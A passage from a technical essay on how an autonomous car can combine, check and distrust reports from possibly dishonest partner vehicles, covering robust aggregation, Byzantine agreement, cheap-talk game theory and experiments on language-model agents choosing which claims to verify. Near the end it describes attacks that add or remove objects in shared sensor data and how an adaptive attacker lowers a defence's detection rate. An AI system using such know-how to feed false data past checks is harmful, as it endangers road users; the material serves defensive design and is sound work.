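Suppose the report of 1.0 came from the only vehicle that could see the pedestrian. The trimmed mean then discards the one report based on evidence. This does no harm with the first set of numbers, because the car should stop at 23% anyway. But at the quiet crossing, four vehicles behind the van might each report the usual 0.001 while the fifth reports 1.0. The trimmed mean is then 0.001, and the car drives on towards a pedestrian whom an honest partner has seen.

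Guo and Kong's theorem doesn't apply to the car here, because it assumes that all honest vehicles are equally well informed. Their paper also shows that without this assumption, a single liar can make the reports useless. Suppose two possible states are equally likely, one honest expert knows the truth, and all the other honest experts know nothing and report 0.5. The informed expert reports 0 or 1, and the liar reports the opposite. In either state, the receiver gets one 0, one 1 and the same set of 0.5s, so its best forecast is 0.5. Adding more uninformed experts doesn't help. With $m$ possible states, $m-1$ liars can have the same effect.

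Lying partners can do more harm when the combined answer depends heavily on a few reports. For squared loss, Guo and Kong bound the worst-case regret by how far an ideal forecaster's answer could move if $k$ honest reports changed. Adding a second vehicle that can see the crossing reduces this sensitivity, but adding ten more behind the van, where they can't see it, does not.

Averaging wastes some of a partner's evidence even when nobody lies. *Robust Forecast Aggregation* (Arieli, Babichenko and Smorodinsky, 2018) considers two honest experts, one of whom knows everything the other knows and possibly more. If the less informed expert reports 0.5 and the better informed one correctly reports 1, the average is 0.75. Averaging has a worst-case regret of 0.0625, measured in squared loss. Always following the more extreme forecast is worse, with a worst-case regret of at least 0.0714, because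 the better informed expert sometimes has the more moderate view. The best possible rule weights the forecasts by a measure of their precision and has a worst-case regret of 0.0225.

In *Prior-Agnostic Robust Forecast Aggregation*, Chen, Peng and Tang (2026) add up weighted log odds and get almost as low, just under 0.0226, for two honest experts with independent evidence. A log-odds rule gives a great deal of influence to a forecast near 0 or 1, whether it comes from an honest witness or an attacker. A car that trims extreme forecasts to stop the attacker will therefore also discard the honest witness's forecast.

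The car can avoid part of this conflict by checking the ETSI field that describes which areas a sender could see, and leaving out vehicles that were merely repeating the base rate before it counts reports. An attacker can still claim to have had a view, though. If two vehicles remain and disagree, the car has no majority, and with only one it can't trim. It must then rely on its trust weight for the witness. At the quiet crossing, if the witness's sensor is perfect and a dishonest sender would report the opposite of the truth, the car should stop when it thinks the probability that the witness is honest is above about 0.91. Sampling groups of vehicles to find a consistent picture can help locate a liar, but it too tends to favour a majority over a lone witness.

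### Agreeing with the other vehicles

Vehicles at a junction may also need to agree with each other, for example on who goes first. A liar can prevent this by telling different vehicles different things. In *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (1982), Lamport, Shostak and Pease asked when honest participants can still agree. They required all honest receivers to settle on the same message, which must be the one the sender sent if the sender is honest. With unsigned messages, this is possible only with at least $3f+1$ participants, where $f$ is the number of faulty ones.

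Three vehicles are too few to cope with one liar. Suppose vehicle A tells C "go", and B tells C that A told it "wait". Either B is lying about what it heard, or A told B and C different things. C can't tell which, so it must obey A's "go" in case B is the liar. But if A is the liar, B has the same reason to obey the "wait" it received, so B and C act differently when they must choose the same action.

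With four vehicles and at most one liar, A can send its message to the other three, which relay it to each other and go by the majority. If one of the receivers lies, each honest receiver still has two true copies out of three. If A lies, the other three relay faithfully what they received, so they all hold the same three messages and reach the same majority.

A signature removes C's difficulty, because B can't forge a signed "wait" from A. Vehicles do sign their messages, but *Consensus in the Presence of Partial Synchrony* (Dwork, Lynch and Stockmeyer, 1988) showed that the limit of $3f+1$ returns, even with signatures, when nobody knows how long messages may take. The vehicles must be able to decide after hearing from only $n-f$ participants, since $f$ may never answer. But the silent ones may be honest but slow, in which case $f$ of those that answered may be lying. The remaining $n-2f$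 honest answers outnumber the lies only if $n>3f$.

The protocol does not ensure that the message is true. If the only vehicle that can see the crossing tells the others the same lie, every honest vehicle will accept it.

Trimming can also help vehicles agree on a number, such as a common speed, even when no vehicle hears from all the others. LeBlanc, Zhang and colleagues (2013) analysed one such rule in *Resilient Asymptotic Consensus in Robust Networks*. Each vehicle repeatedly compares its neighbours' values with its own, drops up to $F$ of the highest values above its own and up to $F$ of the lowest below it, and averages the rest with its own.

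Whether this works depends on who can hear whom. For example, there might be four vehicles on each side of the van, with one side starting at 20 km/h and the other at 40. Each vehicle hears the other three on its side and one on the far side. With $F=1$, every vehicle drops the one value that differs from its own, so the two sides never agree, even though nobody is lying.

The honest vehicles will converge on a shared value if none of them has more than $F$ lying neighbours and if, for any two separate groups of vehicles, at least one group contains a vehicle that hears from at least $2F+1$ vehicles outside that group. Up to $F$ of those outside vehicles may lie, which leaves at least $F+1$ honest values. If these are all above or all below the vehicle's own value, trimming can't remove them all. The shared value falls within the range the honest vehicles started from, but it isn't necessarily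 their average. Convergence may take many rounds, and the car keeps moving in the meantime.

### Two senders who both want more braking

The rules so far assume that a liar might report anything. A receiver that knows what its partners want can sometimes learn the exact truth from just two of them, even if both are biased.

On the earlier scale, where the car's best braking runs from 0 to 1, two vehicles might both see the exact state and want the car to brake harder than is best. They report at the same moment, and the car acts on the lower number. If one reports the truth, the other gains nothing by exaggerating, because the car ignores the higher number. Reporting too low a number makes the car brake less, which neither wants. Honest reporting is therefore an equilibrium, however large the biases.

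Whether partners report simultaneously or in turn affects how much they reveal. Krishna and Morgan studied both cases in 2001. *Cross-verification and Persuasive Cheap Talk* (Atakan, Ekmekci and Renou, 2021) summarizes the result that an equilibrium revealing everything exists when messages are simultaneous, but not when they are sent in turn. Under the rule of taking the lower number, for example, the first sender exaggerates a little, and the second, having heard it, repeats the exaggerated number because it also wants more braking. In *A Model of Expertise*, Krishna and Morgan proved that when two experts speak in turn, consulting both is never better than consulting one if their biases are in the same direction, but always helps if their biases are opposed. A car that relies on two partners with the same bias should therefore want each to report before hearing the other.

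### Opposed senders and the problem of noise

With opposed biases and simultaneous reports, the receiver can also learn everything, but only by threatening to choose a bad action when the reports disagree. Suppose one partner wants 0.12 more braking than is best and the other wants 0.12 less. If their reports match, the car brakes by that amount. If the first reports 0.5 and the second 0.4, the car doesn't brake at all. If the true state was 0.4, the first partner lied, wanting 0.52, and got 0. If it was 0.5, the second lied, wanting 0.38, and got 0. In either case, the partner who lied would have done better by telling the truth. In this model, such threats can support full honesty whenever the sizes of the two biases add up to no more than half the scale.

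The car has to punish both partners because a mismatch shows that somebody lied but not who. Atakan and colleagues examine when a single response can deter both. In their model, two experts with the same preferences first choose what to observe and then report it. They can choose the same observation, which makes every lie detectable, and there is always a response to a mismatch that leaves neither expert better off than honesty would have. The experts do as well as if they could commit to telling the truth. If their observations were unrelated, comparing the reports would not reveal a lie.

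These threats become absurd as soon as sensors are imprecise. If two honest vehicles measured 0.401 and 0.400, the mismatch would keep the car from braking. Ambrus and Lu (2013), in *Almost Fully Revealing Cheap Talk with Imperfectly Informed Senders*, point out that such equilibria break down under any amount of noise, because reports then differ even when nobody lies. They cite Battaglini's proof that two senders with opposed biases cannot reveal everything on a one-dimensional scale with one type of noise.

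Ambrus and Lu reply that the senders can still reveal almost everything if the scale is long compared with their biases. They give each sender half of a code. Suppose the braking scale is divided into 100 cells of width 0.01, numbered 00 to 99. The second sender reports the last digit of the cell. The first adds the cell's two digits and reports the last digit of the sum. For cell 47, the second sender reports 7 and the first reports 1, from which the car can work out the 4. Either report alone would leave ten possible cells spread across the scale.

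With this numbering, any two different cells with the same report from either sender are at least nine cells apart, so a sender that lies while the other is honest moves the braking by at least 0.09. If the sender's bias is 0.03, lying leaves the braking at least 0.055 from the level it wants, while telling the truth leaves it at most 0.035 away. The car learns which of 100 cells contains the state, whereas from one sender with that bias it could learn at most which of four intervals contains it. Every pair of digits belongs to some cell, so the car never has to respond to an impossible pair.

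The method suits noise in which a sender usually sees the exact state but occasionally sees something unrelated. If sensors are always slightly off, a sender near the edge of a cell can't tell which digit its partner will report, and lying near the edges can make the scheme fail. Ambrus and Lu then need a neutral mediator or a second round of messages. Even with the first kind of noise, the wrong digit from a sender that completely misreads the scene puts the car's braking off by about a third of the scale on average.

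### Asking each partner about something different

When the car has two things to decide, it may not need an artificial code. Suppose it must choose how hard to brake and how far to move left. One partner wants more braking than is best but agrees with the car about position. The other wants more room on one side but agrees about braking. The car can take its position from the first partner and its braking from the second, since each has no reason to lie about the choice it then controls.

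Battaglini's *Multiple Referrals and Multidimensional Cheap Talk* (2002) showed that two senders whose biases point in different directions can generally reveal everything in this way, however large the conflict of interest. For each sender, the car must find a direction in which that sender doesn't want to move the decision. If a sender's loss is the distance between the decision and its preferred point, this direction is at right angles to its bias. When the car would otherwise choose the right point, the decision is a distance $B$ from the point preferred by a sender with a bias of size $B$. Moving the decision a distance $s$ at right angles to the bias increases that distance to $\sqrt{B^2+s^2}$, so the sender does best by not moving it.

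The senders' interests may not line up neatly with braking and position. Suppose the first partner wants 45 units less than is best on one choice and 45 more on the other. It has no reason to misreport their sum. If the second wants 45 more on both, it has no reason to misreport their difference. Let the right answer be 100 and 200, and suppose each partner adds its bias and reports its preferred point:

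| | First choice | Second choice | What the car uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| First partner's report | 55 | 245 | Sum: 300 |
| Second partner's report | 145 | 245 | Difference: second is 100 higher |
| Average of the reports | 100 | 245 | |
| Combined correctly | 100 | 200 | |

Both partners exaggerate the second choice by the same amount, so comparing or averaging their reports on that choice alone can't reveal the error.

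Vespa and Wilson (2016), in *Communication with multiple senders*, tested whether people can do this, with 249 students in New York. The two choices were directions on two circles, measured in whole degrees, which gave 129,600 possible states. Two senders saw the state, the receiver knew their biases, and each player earned more the closer the final decision was to his or her own preferred point. The main treatments kept the same conflict of interest, apart from rounding, and only rotated the biases. The efficiency scores for the last five rounds run from 0% for an uninformed choice to 100% for the exact state:

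| First sender's bias | Second sender's bias | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|
| 0° and 60° | 60° and 0° | 77% |
| −30° and 50° | 50° and 30° | 56% |
| −45° and 45° | 45° and 45° | 39% |

In the first treatment, where the receiver only had to follow one sender on each circle, 58 of 240 decisions matched the state exactly. In the other two treatments, 1 of 665 decisions did.

Most of the loss came from the receivers. Senders in all treatments tended to exaggerate in the direction of their own bias, but they did so less consistently in the rotated treatments. This inconsistency accounts for at most half of the fall. Receivers treated the circles as separate problems. In the last treatment, they should have changed their choice on each circle by half a degree for every degree of disagreement on the other, but the estimated changes were close to zero. Within each circle they behaved sensibly. They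 took a weighted average of the reports when the senders' biases were opposed, and when both biases pointed the same way, they often took the less exaggerated report and subtracted something from it.

Lai, Lim and Wang (2015), in *An Experimental Analysis of Multidimensional Cheap Talk*, used a simpler game with two possible values on each of two dimensions and also found that two senders convey more information than one. But Vespa and Wilson report that senders in this experiment revealed less when a lie could make the combined messages imply an impossible state. Vespa and Wilson used circles in their own experiment because circles have no ends. Real scales have limits, so the same problem could arise on the road.

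Software can easily calculate the sum and the difference, but it would have difficulty knowing the biases. Suppose the first partner's bias is −30 and 50, but the car assumes −45 and 45 and still trusts the sum. The partner does best by raising the sum by 20, which moves each choice by 10 units, a tolerable error. *Robustness of full revelation in multisender cheap talk* (Meyer, Moreno de Barreda and Nafziger, 2019) offers some further reassurance for receivers that are unsure of both the direction and the size of the biases. In its model, whenever full revelation is possible, one version of it punishes small deviations only slightly. However, an attacker could report any sum it liked and move the decision as far along that line as the scale allows.

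### When to trim and when to rely on motives

Trimming needs at least $2k+1$ vehicles that have seen the same thing. Methods that rely on motives can work with two senders because they either use each report for something the other can't provide or use the two to check each other. For the same reason, one sender with unexpected aims can defeat them. For example, if the car acts on the lower of two braking reports, an attacker can stop it from braking by reporting 0.

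Suppose each vehicle has a 1% chance of being under an attacker's control, independently of the others. A method that relies on two partners' motives is exposed about 2% of the time. A trimmed mean of five reports with $k=1$ is exposed only if at least two of the five are compromised, which happens about 0.1% of the time. This difference matters when the car is deciding whether to skip a stop, because its threshold of about 1% lies between the two risks. The advantage disappears if all five vehicles run the same flawed software, or if four of them have copied the fifth's report.

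With only two partners, the car can't trim extreme reports. When choosing how large a gap to leave, for example, it could reasonably rely on the partners' motives, because a mistake would do little harm and it has good evidence of what both want. When deciding whether to drive through a crossing it can't see, it should use its trust weights and stop if they are too low.

With more partners, the receiving agent can both trim extreme reports and subtract a known bias, since trimming doesn't remove a bias that all the senders share. Suppose the right amount of braking is 0.40, four vehicles each add a known bias of 0.12, and an attacker reports 1.0. The plain average is 0.62. Trimming one report from each end gives 0.52, and subtracting the shared bias gives 0.40.

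## Choosing what to verify before the deadline

Trust weights and trimming use only the reports the car already has. If there is time, the car can also run its own checks, such as scanning the crossing again or querying a roadside camera. It rarely has time to check everything, so it needs a way to choose which checks are worth running.

### What one check is worth

The value of information is how much a check lowers the expected loss from the decision, before subtracting the loss from making the check. In the crossing example, the chance of a pedestrian is 5%, the partner has a trust weight of 0.9, and dishonest senders report the opposite of the truth. As before, a needless stop has a loss of 1 and a collision a loss of 100, so the action threshold is 0.99%. Suppose the car can make a quick check that is wrong 10% of the time, whether or not anyone is there, and that its errors are independent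 of the partner's. A positive result multiplies the odds of a pedestrian by 9, and a negative one divides them by 9.

After a report of "pedestrian", the chance of a pedestrian is 28%. A negative check lowers it to 4%, which is still above the threshold for stopping. The car will stop whatever the result, so the check is useless.

After a report of "clear", the chance that a pedestrian is there is 0.86%, and without a check the car would drive on with an expected loss of 0.86. A positive check raises the chance to 7%, so the car stops, while a negative one lowers it to 0.1%, so the car drives on. With the check, the car stops needlessly 9.9% of the time, which adds 0.099 to the expected loss, and hits a pedestrian 0.086% of the time, which adds 0.086. The total is 0.18, so the check reduces the expected loss by 0.67.

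In general, a car that follows a check with error rate $r$ makes the wrong choice a fraction $r$ of the time. If $p$ is the chance of a pedestrian before the check, the value of the check is

$$\min(100p,\;1-p)-r\,(1+99p)$$

or zero if this is negative. For the check that is wrong 10% of the time:

| Situation | Chance of a pedestrian | Expected cost without the check | With the check | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
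| Quiet crossing, no report | 0.1% | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0 |
| 5% crossing, partner reports "clear" | 0.86% | 0.86 | 0.18 | 0.67 |
| 5% crossing, no report | 5% | 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.36 |
| 5% crossing, partner reports "pedestrian" | 28% | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0 |

This check can change the decision only if the chance of a pedestrian is between 0.11% and 8.3%, so how suspicious a report looks is a poor guide to whether the car should check it. The car should use its one check on the "clear" report, even though a "clear" raises its trust in the sender and a "pedestrian" report lowers it.

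Higher stakes can make a weak check less useful. *When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?* (2026) proves that a noisy check is worthless outside a certain range of stakes. After "pedestrian", the quick check could change the car's decision only if a collision were less than about 24 times as bad as a needless stop. Above that, even a negative result leaves too much risk for the car to keep going. If a collision were 100 times as bad, the check would help only if it were wrong less than about 2.5% of the time. A perfect check keeps its value, 0.72 here, at any stakes because it always prevents needless stops.

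*Verification Allocation in Stylized LLM Agent Pipelines under Hidden Tool Degradation* (2026) points out that even a perfect check is worthless if the same action is best in every state that is still possible. For instance, a car approaching a red light has to stop whatever the check shows.

Language-model agents often check the wrong thing. Nakayashiki (2026), in *When Stale Constraints Go Unchecked*, gave agents six one-line memories from earlier work and let them look up the sources of two before acting. One memory contained a prohibition that a later record had withdrawn. Agents looked up its source in only about one episode in five, and in the main run only 34 of 150 decisions agreed with the current record. When the experimenter redirected one of the two checks to the outdated memory, 145 of 150 decisions agreed. The redirection relied on knowledge the agents lacked, but in a later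 experiment, a one-sentence instruction to prioritize checking memories that limit an action under consideration worked about as well. Those memories are the most likely to change the decision if they turn out to be wrong.

### When to keep checking

A check also takes time, and its result is useless if it arrives too late to act on. At 15 metres per second, a car needs about 38 metres to stop if it brakes at 3 metres per second squared, and about 19 if it brakes twice as hard. If the crossing is 40 metres away, gentle braking must start in less than 0.2 seconds and hard braking within about 1.4 seconds. Suppose a check takes long enough to rule out the gentle stop, and a needless hard stop carries a loss of 3 instead of 1. After a report of "clear", the expected loss with the check rises from 0.18 to 0.38, which is still much lower than the 0.86 for driving on unchecked.

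If the car has time for several checks, it can decide after each result whether to make another, which statisticians call sequential testing. Suppose the delay from each check counts as a loss of 0.1, the errors of different checks are independent, and the car has time for three. After a report of "clear", the best plan is to drive on if the first check is negative and check again if it is positive. If the second check is also positive, the car stops. Otherwise, it makes a third check and follows that result.

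| Plan after "clear" | Average number of checks | Expected cost of mistakes | Cost of checks | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No check | 0 | 0.86 | 0 | 0.86 |
| One check | 1 | 0.18 | 0.10 | 0.28 |
| Up to three, ending early | 1.2 | 0.11 | 0.12 | 0.23 |
| Always three | 3 | 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.35 |

Always making three checks gives the fewest mistakes but is worse overall than making one. If time runs out after a single positive result, the car should stop, because the chance of a pedestrian is then 7%.

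Considering only one check at a time can miss a useful sequence of checks. A single check after a report of "pedestrian" was worthless, but two negative results in a row would lower the chance of a pedestrian from 28% to 0.5%, and the car could drive on. Planning to make a second check only if the first is negative lowers the expected loss from 0.72 to 0.58, including the loss from the checks themselves. These figures assume that the checks' errors are independent, but two scans by a sensor that can't see past the van will probably make the same mistake.

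In *Calibrate-Then-Act*, Ding, Tomlin and Durrett (2026) tested whether a small language model, Qwen3-8B, could decide when to stop checking. One of three boxes held a prize. The model could commit to a box or first check one, but each check multiplied the eventual reward by a factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1. The paper's rule is to commit once a box's probability exceeds $\gamma$ and otherwise to check the likeliest box. Committing above $\gamma$ is right, because the reward after a check is at most $\gamma$, but checking below it is sometimes a mistake. With probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and $\gamma=0.6$, committing at once earns 0.50 on average, while checking first earns 0.48.

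The model matched the reference policy in 23% of 100 cases when it had to guess the probabilities, and in 94% when the prompt stated them. Its average reward rose from 0.476 to 0.625, close to the reference policy's 0.649. The stated probabilities did not help when the model's step-by-step reasoning was switched off. A receiver built on such a model would need an explicit trust weight and time to reason about it.

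### When the sender expects a check

A sender that expects checks may change what it reports. Suppose a sender gains $g$ if the car stops for an invented pedestrian, and loses $F$ if a check exposes the lie. If the car checks a fraction $q$ of reports before acting, and its checks are never wrong, a lie earns $(1-q)g-qF$ on average. Lying doesn't pay when

$$q>\frac{g}{g+F}$$

With a gain of 1 and a penalty of 9, the car must check 10% of reports. If its checks are wrong 10% of the time, they miss some lies and contradict some honest reports, so the car must check about 12% of reports. Honest senders are then penalized for about 1.2% of their reports.

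The checks that deter lies may not help with the current decision. In the worked example, a single check of a "pedestrian" report had no value, so a car that considers only the present journey would never make one. Any sender that wanted to hold the car back could then lie without being caught. An audit after the car has passed could still deter lies, and it would have no deadline. Because a lie would then always stop the car, auditors would need to check a slightly larger fraction of reports, $g/F$, or 11%.

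A receiver that checks warnings only when it expects to benefit can't eliminate lying. Suppose a perfect check is a tenth as bad for the car as a needless stop, and prevents one whenever a warning is false. The check is then worth making only if more than 10% of warnings are false. If fewer are false, the car stops checking and senders gain from lying again, while if more are false, it always checks and they stop gaining, so in equilibrium exactly 10% of warnings are false. A larger penalty leaves that share unchanged and only reduces how often the car checks. To get below 10%, the car needs a fixed rule that makes it check even when checking isn't worthwhile. Penalties also do little against an attacker willing to lose its certificate after one crash.

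### Evidence the sender can choose to show

Penalties would be unnecessary if senders could back their claims with evidence that can't be false, though a sender could still withhold some of it. In *Persuasion with Verifiable Information*, Titova and Zhang (2025) study messages that must include the true state but may be vague, such as "the right amount of braking is at least 0.5".

In a classic argument, Grossman and Milgrom each argued in 1981 that senders who can either prove what they know or stay silent end up revealing everything. Suppose the right amount of braking is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, and the sender always wants more. If the car learned nothing from silence, it would respond by braking at 0.5, so every sender that could prove a higher number would do so. The car would then infer from silence that the number was below 0.5, and brake at 0.25. Senders between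 0.25 and 0.5 would now want to show their evidence too, and so on down the scale, a process economists call unraveling.

The process stops early if producing evidence lowers the sender's payoff. If braking is worth 1 per unit to the sender and producing the evidence subtracts 0.1, senders below 0.2 stay silent. At 0.2, showing the evidence yields 0.2 minus 0.1, the same as the 0.1 from silence. Some senders may also have no evidence, as when a partner on the road says nothing because its own view is blocked. If 30% of senders have none, the rest reveal theirs only above about 0.35, because their silence could also mean they have none. The receiving car also won't check a claim if the burden of checking outweighs the benefit, and the claim then becomes cheap talk even though the car could have checked it.

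Titova and Zhang point out that unraveling can also fail when the receiver has only two actions. Suppose a sender that wants the car to stop knows the true chance of a pedestrian, which is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1.5%. With no message, the car would assume the average, 0.75%, and drive on. If every sender that sees a chance of 0.5% or more truthfully says only "at least 0.5%", the average among them is 1%, and the car stops. Senders that see 1.4% have no reason to be more precise, since the car already stops for them. Because they don't give the exact number, senders that see 0.6% can also stop the car when it should have driven on.

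### When cheaper checks leave everyone worse off

*Public Persuasion with Endogenous Fact-Checking* (Lukyanov and Safaryan, 2025) shows that making reports cheaper to check can hurt receivers if the sender responds by revealing less. In the model, a sender wants receivers to accept a proposal that they should accept only if it is good. The sender decides in advance how precise a public signal to provide, and pays more for a more precise one. Each receiver sees the signal and can then pay a private cost to learn the truth.

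Suppose one proposal in ten is good, a wrong decision costs a receiver 1, and checking costs are spread evenly between 0 and 1. With the sender's information cost set at 2.5 times the variance of the belief its signal produces, the formulas give the following results when checking costs halve:

| | Checking costs from 0 to 1 | From 0 to 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Public signal | Rules out 80% of proposals and leaves the rest at 50% | None |
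| Receivers who check | 10% | 20% |
| Receiver's expected loss, including checks | 0.075 | 0.090 |
| Sender's payoff | 0.05 | 0.02 |

At the lower costs, every receiver who learned that a proposal had a 50% chance of being good would check it. Only the good proposals would then be accepted, and the sender's gain from them would just cover the cost of the signal, so the sender stops providing one. Receivers check twice as often but lose the information they relied on to judge when checking was worthwhile.

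The result holds only if good proposals are the minority, the sender's information cost is high but not prohibitive, and all receivers have action thresholds close to 50%. If receivers share a 50% threshold but the information cost is below 2 instead of 2.5, easier checks never make the public signal less informative. A car with a threshold near 1% and a partner that can't commit in advance to what it will reveal is in a very different situation.

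Lukyanov and Safaryan also consider receivers that share what they find. Suppose two receivers would each check 70% of the time on their own. If each automatically passes its findings to the other, each checks only 41% of the time and learns the truth 65% of the time. Although they learn the truth less often, they are better off because they save more by checking less than they lose through worse decisions.

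### MixTalk: language models with a few checks to spend

In *Verification Required*, Mahmud, Bagdasarian and Zilberstein (2026) built a game called MixTalk in which one language model tries to persuade another. The sender knows 12 or 24 facts about a job applicant, an insurance claim or a used car, each scored from 0 to 4. It chooses which facts to make claims about and adds a short statement. For some facts, it does best if the receiver guesses the score correctly, and for others, if the receiver guesses high. The receiver has a tool that can check half of the facts, but it can make only 2 to 4 checks when there are 12 facts and 3 to 8 when there are 24. The receiver then estimates the score of every fact.

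The sender incurs a penalty for each claim, as does the receiver for each check. Some of the tools for checking claims are noisy. If an error-free tool contradicts a claim, the sender loses its entire reward for persuasion. Both sides know these rules and each other's goals. Five models played every role against each other, with 90 episodes for each pairing.

The receivers' results in the small game show how much they wasted on checks:

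| Receiver | Accuracy | Spent on checks | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 0.83 | 0.28 | 0.56 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.84 | 0.33 | 0.52 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0.86 | 0.38 | 0.48 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 0.83 | 0.46 | 0.36 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.83 | 1.03 | −0.20 |

Payoff is roughly accuracy minus spending. GPT-4.1-mini, the only model that did not reason before answering, spent more than three times as much as GPT-5-mini and was no more accurate. In the large game, all five models had accuracies between 0.75 and 0.77, so their payoffs again differed mostly because of spending.

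Mahmud and colleagues then gave Grok a summary of how often the best receivers had checked each kind of claim, along with a spending cap. In the large game, Grok spent 19% less on checking and its payoff rose by 6.5%, with no loss of accuracy.

Checks also changed what senders did. The researchers replayed the pairing of a Grok sender and a GPT-5-mini receiver under different rules. When the sender could claim anything and the receiver could not check, the sender invented and exaggerated much more. When the receiver automatically saw the truth about anything the sender disclosed, the sender largely stopped inventing facts but left out more of the unfavourable ones. The receiver was most accurate under full disclosure and least accurate without checks.

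Unraveling works only if receivers treat silence as bad news. In the small game, receivers guessed only slightly below average for facts the sender left out, and in the large game at least three of the five barely lowered their guesses. Some leniency was reasonable, because claims cost money and the sender had no reason to hide every fact. But it also meant a sender could gain by leaving facts out.

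The tournament excluded messages designed to hijack the receiver, such as hidden instructions. Its results show how models use their checks on a self-interested partner, but they are weaker evidence of how models would check a partner controlled by an attacker.

### Tests that could not change the decision

In MixTalk, the best possible choice is too hard to calculate, so Mahmud and colleagues compared models with each other. Chu and Huang (2026), in *Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?*, wrote 324 scenarios simple enough to solve exactly. In each, a model makes three decisions in a row about an unreliable partner, such as whether to rely on it, test it, help it or do the work itself. The prompt includes all the probabilities and costs.

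In one scenario, the model must get three jobs done, and can delegate each to a partner or pay for a guaranteed backup. The first and third jobs are the same kind, and the second is different. The partner has a 0.7 probability of being good at the first kind, and succeeds at it 90% of the time if good and 30% if not. After the first job, there is a 40% chance that a software change resets the partner's ability, making it good or bad with equal probability. If the first job succeeds, the probability that the partner is good rises to 0.875, then falls to 0.725 to account for the possible change. Delegating the last job then has an expected cost of 3.18, less than the 3.50 for the backup. If the first job fails, delegating the last has an expected cost of 5.88, so the backup is better. The result of the second job should not affect this choice.

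Seven models played each scenario once. In 74 scenarios, the model could test one of two contributors before work began, knowing that a random event might later replace one of them. Testing was a mistake in 32 of these and the best choice in the other 42.

| Model | All three decisions optimal, of 324 scenarios | Needless tests, of 32 | Useful tests skipped, of 42 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 96.9% | 0 | 0 |
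| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 81.5% | 26 | 0 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 77.8% | 5 | 2 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 74.7% | 13 | 4 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 62.3% | 29 | 2 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 58.3% | 21 | 8 |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 56.5% | 14 | 5 |

The scores of DeepSeek and Qwen partly reflect answers that the scoring program could not read, which ended a scenario early.

Of the 108 needless tests, 61 had no value because they could change what the model believed about the partner but could not lower its later costs. The check after "pedestrian" was one of these. The other 47 had some value but cost more than they saved. In one case, every model except Sol ran a test that cost 0.30 and saved 0.046. All but one of the 108 tests were of the contributor that would not be replaced. The models seem to have taken into account that such a result would stay relevant, but not whether it would affect what they did.

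Some models also overlooked what they could learn from ordinary work. In one scenario, following a single adviser's route costs slightly more in the first round (1.860) than reserving two advisers' routes (1.837). But using one route shows whether that adviser was right, while reserving both shows only whether at least one was. Over three rounds, the single route costs less, at 8.68 compared with 9.28. In 15 scenarios with this structure, Sol always made the better first choice, Sonnet did so once and Haiku never did. Yet when the researchers offered similar information as an explicit audit in seven matched scenarios, Sonnet bought it every time.

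How often a receiver checks reports is a poor measure of trust, because it may sensibly leave a doubtful report unchecked if it will take the same precaution regardless of the result. *Measurement of Trust in Automation*, a review of research methods, describes checking a teammate's work as a sign of distrust, but notes that people weigh checking against the effort and lost time.

Chu and Huang tried stating the exact probability of each partner's condition in 24 scenarios, but this helped much less than in Ding and colleagues' box game. Luna corrected four decisions but got three others wrong that it had previously got right. In the box game, the best choice follows almost directly from the probabilities. In Chu and Huang's scenarios, the models also had to work out how each result would affect later decisions, which may be why the probabilities alone were not enough.

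### Checking against the clock

None of these models faced a real deadline. The experimenters charged fees or reduced rewards for checking, but the models could think for as long as they needed before choosing.

People under time pressure benefit less from checking. In *How searching under time pressure impacts clinical decision making*, participants answered medical questions, then searched the literature and answered again. Searching raised the share of correct answers from 36% to 65% under low time pressure, but only from 31% to 41% under high time pressure.

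Time pressure may also make people rely more on an automated partner, although the evidence is mixed. Hua, Hancock and Carragher (2025), in *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*, showed 129 people pairs of faces for 2, 5 or 10 seconds and asked whether each pair showed the same person. Participants then saw a simulated recognition system's answer and could change their own. They knew the system was right 92.3% of the time. The system improved accuracy most when the faces had been visible for only 2 seconds. Relying on it more was reasonable, since it was more accurate than the participants. But its wrong answers made them less accurate at every time limit, and they could not look at the faces again to check.

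An earlier experiment by the same researchers found no significant effect, possibly because the task was too easy. *Visual search behavior and performance in luggage screening* also found no sign that people relied more on automation under high time pressure. The study's automated aid was right only 85% of the time, and people were more accurate without it.

The language-model results therefore apply only partly here. Models that run useless tests when they have no deadline could do more harm at a junction, where a useless test can use up the time for a useful one. They might also respond to a deadline by checking too little, and we can't tell from these experiments which would happen. A car can avoid some of the problem if its designers do the calculation in advance. For the check that is wrong 10% of the time, they could store the limits of 0.11% and 8.3%, and the car would only have to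 look up whether a single check could change its decision.

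## Detecting false sensor data shared between vehicles

A car may not have time for a second scan or a query to a roadside camera. It can also check a partner's sensor data against data that other vehicles have already sent, which requires no new measurement. The comparisons it can make depend on how much the vehicles process their data before sharing it.

### What each type of fusion leaves open to checking

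Fusion merges data from several vehicles into one picture of the scene. In early fusion, the receiving vehicle pools the vehicles' raw laser points before it runs its detector. In intermediate fusion, its neural network merges the vehicles' feature maps partway through detection. In late fusion, the receiving vehicle merges only the vehicles' final lists of bounding boxes.

Raw points give the receiver the most to check, because real ones follow the physics of a laser scanner. A beam normally stops at the first solid surface it meets, so a box that many beams seem to have passed through probably doesn't contain a real object. An earlier defence called CARLO looks for such boxes. In Zhang and colleagues' tests on fabricated points, it had a detection rate of 77.7% and a false-positive rate of 3.9%. Once the attacker adapted to the check, detection fell to 63.8% and false positives rose to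 14.7%. Checking the shared points against the car's own camera gave a detection rate of about 80% but a false-positive rate of 26%, because both detectors make mistakes, especially at long range.

The numbers in a feature map have no clear physical meaning. A receiver can check that they lie in the usual range, or compare them with other vehicles' features for the same place. *CP-Guard+* (2025) points out that it is hard to train a classifier to recognize malicious feature maps, because traffic scenes vary so much that the classifier would raise many false alarms.

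With only a box, the receiver can ask little more than whether the object's movement is plausible and whether its own sensors agree. Boxes do have one advantage, which shows up in the success rates of the attacks that Zhang and colleagues simulated:

| Fusion | What vehicles send | Attacks that added an object | Attacks that removed an object |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | Raw points | 86.0% | 87.3% |
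| Intermediate | Feature maps | 90.0% | 99.3% |
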